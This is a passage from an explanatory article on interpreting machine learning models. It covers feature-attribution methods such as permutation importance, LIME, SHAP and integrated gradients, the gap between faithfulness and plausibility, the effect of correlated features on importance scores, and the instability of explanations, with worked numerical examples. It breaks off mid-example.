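# Challenges in interpreting machine learning models and the limits of explanation methods

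## What is an explanation of a model, and what would make it correct?

An explanation of a machine learning model describes why the model produces its outputs. Some explanations score how much each input contributed to a prediction. Others trace the computation through the model's internal parts. A language model can also write out reasons for its own answer in plain sentences. Doctors may want an explanation before they act on a diagnosis, rejected loan applicants may want to know what to change, and engineers use explanations to find faults. It is often easy to produce an explanation but much harder to find out whether it is true of the model, and researchers have not settled on a definition of "true" here.

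A machine learning model is a function that an algorithm has learned from data. It takes in features (a patient's age, the brightness of a pixel, a word in a review) and returns a prediction, such as the probability of a disease or a label for a picture. During training, the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions fit a large collection of past cases. Because people don't write the rules by hand, there is no author who can explain why a rule is there.

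A small model needs no separate explanation. If a credit score equals twice the income minus the debt, the formula fully explains the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, likewise say that a simple model is its own best explanation, and that a complex one cannot be because people cannot follow it. Anyone who has a neural network's file can print every parameter, but they would find what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describe as millions of variables in a web of dependencies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observe that people cannot follow even a plain weighted sum once it has hundreds or thousands of terms. They add that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. An understandable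 explanation of a complex model therefore has to leave something out, and these omissions cause many of the problems with explanations.

Most methods use a separate procedure to explain a model after it has been trained, and researchers call the result a post hoc explanation. A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global one covers the model's behaviour across a whole dataset.

### The main methods

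Permutation importance is global. In 2001 Breiman, in *Random Forests*, took a trained collection of decision trees, shuffled the values of one feature across the cases so that each case received some other case's value, and recorded how far the error rose. One of his datasets held the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, and the model had to predict each member's party. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A model with only that vote to go on did about as well as one with all sixteen. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give a version for any fixed model:

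importance of a feature = (expected error with that feature shuffled) ÷ (expected error with the data intact)

A value of 2 means the error doubles, and a value of 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature.

LIME is local, and it works by imitation. Ribeiro and his co-authors cut an input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. They generate thousands of variants with some pieces missing, run the model on all of them, and fit a simple linear model g to the outputs. Variants close to the original count for more. In symbols, LIME picks the g that minimises

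Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the model, z runs over the variants, π(z) is the weight for closeness and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short. The coefficients of g are the explanation. For a patient whom a model has diagnosed with flu, the list might show "sneeze" and "headache" counting towards the diagnosis and "no fatigue" against it.

Such a list can reveal flaws in a model that its accuracy alone would not. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation gave weight to the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

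Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to evaluate what a player can expect from a game with several players, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, recounts. In machine learning the features are the players and the model's output is the sum to divide. Suppose the features arrive one at a time, and credit each with the change in output at its arrival. The credit depends on who came earlier, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

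φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is the set of features that arrive before feature i, and v(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S. SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee, is a family of methods that compute or estimate these values for model predictions. They proved that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must sum to the prediction (counting a constant for the starting point), an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. People often take the theorem as a reason to prefer SHAP, but it applies only after somebody has decided what v(S) means, and that decision affects the scores.

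Integrated gradients suit neural networks, whose output changes smoothly enough to have a slope, or gradient, for each feature. The slope at the input itself can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x is the only thing that moved the output. They therefore choose a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, and add up the slopes along the straight line from there to the actual input x:

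IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

Permutation importance, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give each feature a number. A counterfactual explanation instead gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the output. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Such explanations are easy to understand and need no access to the model's internals, but someone must choose how to measure the size of a change, since income in pounds and age in years have no common scale. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies the definition of distance as a key challenge for the whole approach. Several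 changes can also tie for smallest. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) keeps all of them and joins them with "or", so the explanation might read "had the second or the third feature been different".

### What stands in for a missing feature

The problem of what v(S) means extends well beyond SHAP. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 methods that measure a feature's influence by removing it, including permutation tests, LIME and SHAP. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so a method that "removes" a feature from a fixed model has to put some value in its place.

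Methods differ in what they substitute for removed features. Some use zeros, LIME greys out patches of an image, and others blur them. Blurring does not fully remove large objects, so a blurred mountain is still recognisable. Many methods draw replacement values from other cases in the data, either ignoring or preserving the correlations between features. Training a separate model for every subset of features avoids the need for substitutes, but the scores then describe a collection of models, not the full model's behaviour on partial inputs.

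### A worked example

Take a model with two features and the score

f = 2a + b + ab

and explain its output at a = 1, b = 1, with a baseline of a = 0, b = 0. The model gives 4 at the input and 0 at the baseline. With only a switched on it gives 2, and with only b switched on it gives 1. Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order of arrival | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
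| b, then a | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Shapley value (average) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The values sum to 4, as they should. Integrated gradients gives the same two values. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for a is 2 + b, which rises linearly from 2 to 3 and averages 2.5. The slope for b is 1 + a, which averages 1.5.

This arithmetic is correct, but the scores don't show that a and b interact. The product ab contributes 1 to the output, and the Shapley calculation splits that 1 evenly between the two features. A different model, g = 2.5a + 1.5b, has no interaction but receives the same scores at the same input, so a reader who has only the scores 2.5 and 1.5 cannot tell f from g. That reader would naturally guess that returning a to 0 lowers the output by 2.5. This is correct for g, but the output of f falls by 3, from 4 to 1.

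The scores also depend on both the model and the baseline. If we change the baseline to a = 1, b = 0, feature a gets no credit because its value is then the same in the baseline and the input.

### Faithful or merely convincing

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator attached to a classifier and trained on human-written explanations will probably produce plausible ones, but nothing in the set-up ties them to what the classifier computes.

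Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of unfaithful explanations with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. An unfaithful explanation that looks odd may at least make the judge suspicious. They think the worst case may be an unfaithful explanation that is persuasive, which leads the judge to rely on a reason that played no part in the prediction.

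Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test whether it is faithful, because if they already knew how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with the reasons a human expert would give has the same flaw, since a model can be right for bad reasons, and an explanation of a wrong answer should look wrong. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is mistaken. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection to how the model reached its answers.

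They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so every method will depart from the model on some input. They call for a graded notion of faithfulness, under which a method could be faithful enough for one task or region of inputs but not for another. Researchers have not yet agreed on a scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

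### Faithful to what?

An explanation of a model may describe the model's behaviour (which outputs go with which inputs), its mechanism (the computation inside the model that produces those outputs), or the world that the data came from. A statement can be correct about one of these and false about another, and much confusion comes from treating a claim about one as a claim about another.

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as the score in the worked example shows. One program could compute 2a + b + ab term by term. Another could add 1 to a, add 2 to b, multiply the results and subtract 2. The two programs agree on every input, since (a + 1)(b + 2) − 2 = 2a + b + ab. Integrated gradients gives both the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues designed the method this way because they hold that two networks with identical outputs should get identical attributions, however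 their insides differ. That requirement is sensible for a method about behaviour, but it means that integrated gradients cannot show which of the two programs is running. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model, for instance by ablation, which removes or overwrites a part of a network to see what changes.

Counterfactual explanations also describe a model's behaviour. Wachter and colleagues state that their explanations describe how a decision depends on external facts, not the internal logic behind it. They also state that a counterfactual need not reflect reality. If you trust someone because she is a Capricorn, "you would not have trusted her had she been born in May" correctly explains your belief, even though Capricorns are no more trustworthy than other people.

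An explanation can be correct about a model and still mislead people about the world, as a simulation in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) shows. Molnar, König and colleagues generated 20 features and a target at random, so that no feature was related to the target, and trained a standard model on a small sample. The model learned accidental patterns in that sample. SHAP correctly showed that the model was using a number of the features, and permutation importance on fresh test data correctly showed that none of them helped it predict new cases. The SHAP scores would be useful to somebody who wanted to know what drives this model's outputs, but would badly mislead somebody who took them as evidence about the target. Molnar and colleagues note that most methods interpret the model, while analysts often want to learn about the process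 behind the data.

### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which the standard analyses of the time seemed to show a dead salmon responding to emotional scenes. The paper sorts the failures of explanation methods into four kinds, which call for different remedies.

Estimation error is ordinary statistical error. A result may change with another random seed or sample, or it may come from running many tests without correcting for their number. An analyst who tests hundreds of internal quantities for correlation with a label, each at the usual 5% threshold, will probably find several correlations by chance. Standard statistical practice deals with this.

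Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen with their own method. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", a list of important patches cannot show this, because the tint is everywhere. The worked example has a mild case, where the weighted sum that best fits 2a + b + ab at its four on-off combinations is off by 0.25 at each one. More data would not reduce the misfit, but the analyst can measure and report it.

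A third failure is to measure one thing and claim another. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from a network's internal activity, and they may take success as a sign that the network computes the property. But a probe can recover a word's part of speech even from a network with random weights, because the numbers that represent the word at the input already contain much of that information. Running the same probe on a randomised copy of the network reveals much of the difference between what can be read from the activity and what the network computes.

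*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem. Several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, so a method that returns only one has chosen it arbitrarily. For example, a network might copy its input to two internal parts, A and B, and output 1 if either part is 1. Switching off B never changes the output, which suggests that A alone produces it. But switching off A never changes the output either, which suggests the same of B. Testing more inputs would not settle the question, and neither would preferring the simpler explanation, since the two are equally simple. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 does rule out B alone, because the output becomes 1. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out A alone. The right tests are obvious in a network this small, but finding them is an open problem in large networks, where backup routes may operate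 only in some contexts.

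## Why do correlated features make importance scores misleading?

In most datasets the features are correlated. People with high incomes tend to have large mortgages, and neighbouring pixels tend to be about equally bright. Permutation importance and SHAP change some features while holding others fixed. If they break the correlations, they run the model on inputs that never occur, but versions that preserve the correlations can assign importance to features that the model ignores. Both problems arise for a single fixed model, so they are separate from the changes in importance rankings that retraining tends to cause.

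### Inputs that never occur

Suppose a medical model uses a patient's sex and pregnancy status. As Hooker, Mentch and Zhou point out in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), shuffling pregnancy status across patients creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The importance score then depends on the model's predictions for pregnant men, which no training cases constrain.

Statisticians call this extrapolation. Pfister and Bühlmann (2026), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define it as inference about a function outside the support of the data. The support is the region where data can fall, and a case can lie outside it even if each of its values is common on its own.

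A small model shows how much this can matter. Take two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let

f = x₁ + k(x₁ − x₂)²

In real cases, the two features are close together, so the squared term is small. Its average is k times the variance of their difference. That variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so the term averages 0.2k. Shuffling x₂ removes the correlation, which raises the variance to 1 + 1 = 2 and the term's average to 2k, ten times as much.

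Most of that increase comes from cases that the real data would almost certainly not contain. In the real data, a gap of 3 between x₁ and x₂ is 6.7 standard deviations from the average gap, so no dataset of realistic size would include one. After shuffling, about one case in 30 has a gap that large.

The effect on the importance score is larger still. Write B for the real difference x₁ − x₂ and A for the difference after shuffling. The mean squared change in the output is

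k² · E[(A² − B²)²] = k² · (12 + 0.12 − 0.84) = 11.28k²

If the model's only errors are random noise, this is also the rise in its squared error. With k = 0.5, the rise is 2.82 for x₂ and 4.82 for x₁. So x₂ gets more than half the score of x₁, although it appears only in the squared term, which accounts for about 2% of the output's variance on real cases.

The data also do little to determine k. Models with k = 0 and k = 0.5 differ by only 0.1 on average over real cases, and a training algorithm could easily settle on either when the data are noisy. But x₂'s score is zero in the first model and 2.82 in the second.

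Hooker and his co-authors separate two objections to such a score. The first is that the shuffled cases may not matter in a given application, even though the score correctly describes what a known, fixed function does on them. The second is that the score can be a biased estimate of a feature's importance in the true relationship between features and outcome, because a learned model may depart from that relationship where there were no data.

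Their simulation measures this bias. They generated outcomes from a linear formula with ten features:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Only x₁ and x₂ were correlated, and the experimenters varied how strongly. In a linear model whose features share a scale, permutation importance is proportional to the squared coefficient, regardless of correlation. The correct ranking therefore has x₁ and x₂ tied with x₃, x₄ and x₅, and below x₉ and x₁₀.

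When Hooker and colleagues applied permutation importance to machine learning models trained on such data, x₁ and x₂ scored too high, and the bias grew with the correlation. Both could outrank x₉ or x₁₀, the only features with larger coefficients. Neural networks behaved differently from random forests but had similar problems. The true formula does nothing unusual where x₁ and x₂ differ, so the inflated scores must come from what the models learned, or failed to learn, about that region. An analyst who repeatedly discards the lowest-scoring feature could keep two near-duplicates and lose a stronger predictor.

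### Dividing credit for shared information

Correlation can make importance scores misleading even when the model behaves well on every input. For example, with the same two features, we might explain the output of f = x₁, which ignores x₂, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1.

To compute Shapley values, we need the value v(S) when only some features are present. Marginal Shapley values fill in a missing feature with its average behaviour across all the data. Conditional Shapley values use only the cases that match the features still present. The two versions differ in one row:

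| Features present | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With only x₂ present, the marginal version averages x₁ over all cases and gets 0. The conditional version averages x₁ only over cases with x₂ = 1, and gets 0.9 when the correlation is 0.9.

Now let the features arrive in each order. In the marginal version x₁ always adds 1 and x₂ always adds 0, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, if x₁ arrives first it adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ arrives first it adds 0.9 and leaves only 0.1 for x₁. Averaging the two orders gives

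φ₁ = (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55

φ₂ = (0 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.45

The share of x₂ is half the correlation, so it approaches one half as the features become identical. Extrapolation does not cause the difference between the two answers, and more data would not remove it.

### Which version is right?

Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) with the conditional average when they introduced SHAP. Because that average is hard to compute, they assumed that features are independent and approximated it with the marginal average. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal average is the right quantity, and that attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average made it worse.

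One argument depends on the difference between setting a feature's value and observing it. A program's inputs cause its output, however the things they describe are related in the world. To find the effect of x₂ on the output, one should therefore set x₂ to the value of interest and average the output while the other inputs vary as they normally do. This gives the marginal average. Observing that x₂ = 1, by contrast, also changes what one expects x₁ to be. For example, suppose the model is f = x₁ and the two features are always equal, either both 0 or both 1. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average, and conditional Shapley values credit x₂ with half of that difference even though the model doesn't use x₂.

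Janzing and colleagues also compared the versions on linear models, including 1,000 small ones built from smartphone movement data. They took the correct attribution to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, and the marginal values came closer to it. But for a linear model that product is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison was almost bound to favor the marginal version.

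Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take a different view: v(S) should be the best guess at the model's output for somebody who knows only the features in S. A person who knows that x₂ = 1 would guess that x₁ is about 0.9 rather than 0. Under squared error, the best guess is the conditional average. The paper warns that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

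In one experiment from *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) built datasets of 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector separated the two groups with 100% accuracy. An explanation of an outlier counted as correct if it gave the five highest scores to the first five features. Marginal explanations failed about a quarter of the time at the lowest noise level and two-thirds of the time at the highest, while conditional explanations failed far less often.

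This test is biased because it checks the explanations against how the experimenters made the outliers, which may not be how the detector identifies them. Their diagnosis of the errors is stronger evidence. They computed the marginal scores by mixing values from different cases, and the detector often flagged these mixtures as outliers even without the five unusual values, so the procedure itself introduced outliers.

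Their other main argument is that marginal Shapley values can hide a bias. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but the marginal value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

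A defender of marginal values could reply that zero is correct, since the altered network presumably made its predictions from other features that correlate with sex. The disagreement is largely about what an explanation should show. A conditional score can be high for a column that the program ignores, so it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the program uses a forbidden column. The marginal score would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the decisions track sex.

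Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on the purpose, and Gnasso (2026) agrees in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*. Gnasso ran both versions on the same simulated data, using the model f = 2x₁ + x₃ and an unused feature x₂ with a correlation of 0.8 to x₁. The global scores divide up the variance of the model's output. The exact marginal scores are 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the exact conditional scores are 2.72 and 1.28. In 60 simulated datasets of 500 cases, x₂ was statistically significant every time under the conditional method and 5% of the time under the marginal method, which is the expected rate of false alarms. Both methods were correct, because they estimate different quantities. Since both are called SHAP, a table of SHAP values is hard to interpret unless its author states which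 version produced it. Gnasso notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, default to the marginal version.

For an accurate model, conditional values also describe the data. Frye and colleagues predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs, and trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features. They then divided the forests' accuracy among the features, and the resulting scores agreed with the conditional values for the single forest trained on all ten. Conditional values therefore suit someone who wants to know which features carry information about an outcome.

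Neither version shows how the prediction would change if a person's x₂ really changed, because x₁ might change as a result. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) therefore proposes scores that count a feature's total effect on the prediction, split into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. In the example f = x₁, such a score would give x₂ the full 0.45 if x₂ causes x₁, and nothing if x₁ causes x₂ or some third factor causes both. Computing these scores requires knowing at least roughly which features cause which, and a correlation of 0.9 is compatible with all three arrangements.

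### Remedies and their costs

A partial dependence plot, a common way to show a feature's effect, sets the feature to the same value t in every case, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values of t. Like shuffling, this can create unrealistic inputs when features are correlated. For x₂ in the model f = x₁ + k(x₁ − x₂)², the plot gives the curve k(1 + t²), which rises by 4k between t = 0 and t = 2. Some methods avoid unrealistic inputs by making only small changes.

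Accumulated local effects are an alternative. The analyst divides the range of x₂ into narrow intervals. For each case in an interval, the method moves x₂ from the interval's lower edge to its upper edge, leaves the other features alone and records the change in the output. It averages these changes within each interval and adds the averages along the range. Every input it uses is close to a real case. In the example, the slope of f with respect to x₂ is −2k(x₁ − x₂). Among cases with x₂ = t, the average of x₁ is 0.9t, so the average slope is 0.2kt and the accumulated curve is 0.1kt². It rises by 0.4k between 0 and 2, a tenth of the rise in the partial dependence plot. For the model f = x₁, which doesn't use x₂, the curve for x₂ is flat.

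However, the curve describes the whole dataset and does not explain any single prediction. Different cases are used for different stretches of the curve, so it does not show how one person's prediction would change if their x₂ moved from one end to the other. The analyst must also choose the intervals. Very narrow intervals contain few cases and give noisy averages, while wide ones bring back some of the extrapolation.

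Conditional permutation shuffles x₂ only between cases with similar values of the other features, or draws new values from an estimate of the distribution of x₂ given those features. With k = 0.5, this reduces the score of x₂ from 2.82 to about 0.04, which is much closer to the small role x₂ plays in real cases.

Estimating that distribution requires another statistical model, which can be wrong. The subtitle of the paper by Hooker and colleagues says that variable importance "requires at least one more model". Several groups have worked on making this extra model accurate without much computation. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* reports that ordinary permutation can flag unimportant features as important when features are correlated, and that conditional permutation keeps these false positives at the intended rate. *Trustworthy Feature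 Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) first maps each feature onto a normal distribution, where correlations are easier to handle, then makes the restricted change and maps the values back. In its tests, this method identified the features that had generated the data much better than unrestricted shuffling did.

Conditional permutation also changes what the score means. In the model f = x₁, ordinary shuffling of x₁ gives a score of 2. Conditional permutation gives 0.38, even though x₁ is the only feature the model uses. This is because x₂ nearly determines x₁, so the replacement values stay close to the originals. A low conditional score can therefore mean either that the model hardly uses a feature or that other features nearly duplicate it.

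Dropping a feature and refitting the model avoids artificial inputs. The analyst trains one model with the feature and one without it, then compares their errors on new data. Suppose the outcome is x₁ plus noise. Without x₁, the best model uses 0.9x₂ instead, and the squared error rises by only 0.19. Without x₂, the error does not rise. But deleting both features because of these low scores would raise the error by 1, because the model would have nothing left to predict from.

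Refitting requires one training run per feature, which may be impractical for a large model, and the scores no longer describe only the original model. Hooker and his co-authors still favour it for learning about the data, ideally combined with conditional replacement values, which they call essentially the gold standard. They add that refitting can still give surprising results, because even a shuffled feature can substantially improve a model's predictions when the signal in the data is weak.

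### Estimating importance from limited data

A method can be designed to measure a sensible quantity and still estimate it poorly from the available data. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) studied this problem in a recent class of models that predict from labelled rows supplied as context, without separate training on each dataset. They first had to decide what counts as the correct importance, and they used four definitions.

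One of their examples shows how far the definitions can diverge. Let Z and W be independent features, let the outcome be Z × W plus noise, and let Q be a stand-in for Z that plays no part in the outcome. If Q has a correlation of 0.9 with Z, the correct answers are:

| Definition of importance | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the outcome depend on it? | yes | yes | no |
| Predictive value on its own | 0 | 0 | 0 |
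| Extra value once all the others are known | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of predictive value | 0.230 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

No feature predicts anything alone, because the sign of Z × W depends on both factors. Q has a positive Shapley value because it improves predictions when W is present and Z is not. An analyst who saw only one row of this table could infer little about the others.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three boosted decision tree programs and a penalised linear model. They used 48 scenarios with 50 simulated datasets each, varying the sample size, the number of features, the correlation within feature pairs and the form of the relationship. The foundation models were clearly better at finding which features had predictive value on their own. On nonlinear relationships they scored 0.94 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect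 selection, compared with 0.77 to 0.85 for the trees. Part of this gap may be because the single-feature trees reused settings chosen for the full set of features.

The selections were closer in quality for the value a feature adds beyond the others, measured by dropping the feature and refitting. The foundation models generally did well, with an exception under strong correlation. With 1,000 cases, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome made only of products, TabPFN-3 scored 0.67 and TabICLv2 scored 0.57, while the trees averaged 0.75. Better predictions do not guarantee better importance scores, particularly when two features are near-duplicates.

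Gnasso found a similar limit for conditional Shapley importance. Most software reports these scores without a margin of error, so he derived confidence intervals for them. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With 500 cases and five independent features, his intervals did so in 91% to 96% of simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the rate fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. The second feature's rate was already down to 78% at a correlation of 0.6. These figures come from 60 simulations each, so they are rough, but the decline is too large to be chance. More data did not fix the intervals at 0.9, because the standard error formula understates how much the scores vary when one feature almost determines another.

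That result held even though the method assumed the right kind of dependence between the features, which analysts can rarely be sure of with real data. In another simulation, Gnasso generated two features that were most strongly related at low values and fitted a dependence model that did not allow for this. Coverage for the two features fell to 80% and 88%.

For correlations of about 0.9 and above, Gnasso recommends giving the correlated features one joint score. Aas and colleagues had also proposed combining the Shapley values of dependent features, and *groupShapley* (2021) computes Shapley values for whole groups. Treating x₁ and x₂ as a single player removes both problems in the worked examples. The method replaces the two values together, so it never creates a case in which they differ greatly. For f = x₁ at (1, 1), the pair scores 1 in both the marginal and conditional versions. The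 two versions always give the same scores if the groups are independent of each other.

Real features seldom fall into independent groups, so the analyst has to decide where to divide them, and the scores depend on that decision. A joint score also doesn't show which feature in the group the model uses. If the group contains income and postcode, a regulator or a rejected applicant may want to know which of the two the model used.

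## Why can one prediction receive several different explanations?

Even after an analyst chooses between marginal and conditional scores, the scores for a prediction can still change. Running the same method again can give different scores because of random noise, which more computation reduces. A change to the input too small for anyone to notice can also alter the scores, and this may reflect real unevenness in the model. Switching to another method can change them too, because the two methods may measure different things.

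### Running the same method again

LIME generates random variants of the input, so each run fits its linear model to different data. SHAP programs also sample, because calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of features. With 16 features there are 65,536 subsets, and the output for each must be averaged over the background data, the rows that supply values for missing features. Most programs therefore use only some of the subsets and a small sample of rows.

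Randomly sampling the background data can change which feature gets the highest score. In the linear model f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the marginal Shapley value of each feature is its value minus its average in the background data. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.9, the scores are 1 and 0.9 if the background is the whole population. In a random sample of 100 rows, each average is typically off by about 0.1, which is as large as the gap between the scores, so x₂ gets the higher score in about 24% of runs. With 1,600 rows, this falls to about 0.2%.

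The scores also depend on which background data the case is compared with. Suppose a credit model adds one point per £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £30,000. If the background data covers all applicants, whose average income is £25,000, income scores +5. If it covers only approved applicants, whose average is £45,000, income scores −15. Both scores are correct because they compare the applicant with different groups, so a larger sample would not remove the difference.

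In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much SHAP explanations vary at a realistic computing budget. They used separate random seeds to train the model and to draw the background rows, and varied one seed at a time. Five runs gave ten pairs of explanations to compare for every test case. Each run used 100 background rows, a common size in SHAP's own tutorials.

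The table shows their results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with the model held fixed and the background rows chosen at random. FT-Transformer had the highest rates of the five model types in this setting.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
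| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

Often only the third and fourth features swap ranks, but on Give Me Some Credit the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. For about two-thirds of the 9,000 test cases there, the five runs did not all have the same top feature. The top feature differed in only 4.4% of pairs on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the rows did on those two small datasets, and less on the two large ones. The second seed did not fully control which subsets SHAP tried, so some of the variation between runs may come from the subsets rather than the rows.

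Conditional Shapley values also varied between runs. In a separate test on the Diabetes dataset, the five runs disagreed about the top feature in 10% to 13% of cases with a conditional method, compared with 14% to 17% with a marginal method.

Hwang and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between score vectors, and by that measure the explanations looked stable. They compared each distance with the typical distance between vectors that divide a fixed amount of credit partly at random. The share of pairs above this reference rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Ranks can change even when the distance is small, because features often have nearly equal scores. If two features score 0.050 and 0.049, a shift of 0.001 in each can reverse their order. A ranked list can also mislead, because it presents a near-tie as a clear difference. Someone who reads only the top three names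 can therefore see a different explanation when the scores have barely changed.

For one applicant in the German Credit data, the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but different runs of the explanation method ranked the features differently. One run ranked credit amount, existing credits and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Over five runs, the rank of existing credits ranged from 2nd to 11th, and no feature was in the top three in at least four runs. This applicant was an extreme case, as the median applicant in the dataset had three features that were in the top three at least four times.

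Explanations were generally steadier for confident predictions, those with a probability above 90% or below 10%, than for predictions near 50%. For several types of model on Give Me Some Credit, however, the rankings varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the scores in such cases are small and close together, so slight noise can reorder them.

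A larger background sample usually reduces this disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, raising it from 100 to 1,600 rows cut the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows cut the share to about zero, because eight features have only 256 subsets and the program could try them all. On German Credit, some disagreement remained even with every training row, because the program tried only 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets. The main obstacle to using larger samples is computing time. Explaining the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit once, with 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

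Replacing the random rows with 100 representative ones, each standing for a cluster of similar cases, reduces the variation with less computation. Repeated runs then agreed closely, but their results often differed from explanations that used the full training data as background. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features differed from those in the full-data explanations in 89% of comparisons with clustered rows and in only 6% with random rows. The clustered rows define a slightly different population, so the method was consistently estimating a different quantity. Agreement between runs therefore does not show that the scores are close to the intended ones.

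Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores and ranks over several runs. For the applicant above, this report would list six features whose order the method could not determine, which would be more accurate than any of the five rankings.

### Small changes to the input

Even an explanation free of sampling noise can change sharply between two nearly identical inputs. The change in a model's output is roughly the slope times the size of the step, while the change in the slope is roughly the curvature times the size of the step. If the curvature is high, a tiny step can transform the slope and leave the prediction almost where it was. For example, take

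f = x₁ + 0.01 · sin(1000x₂)

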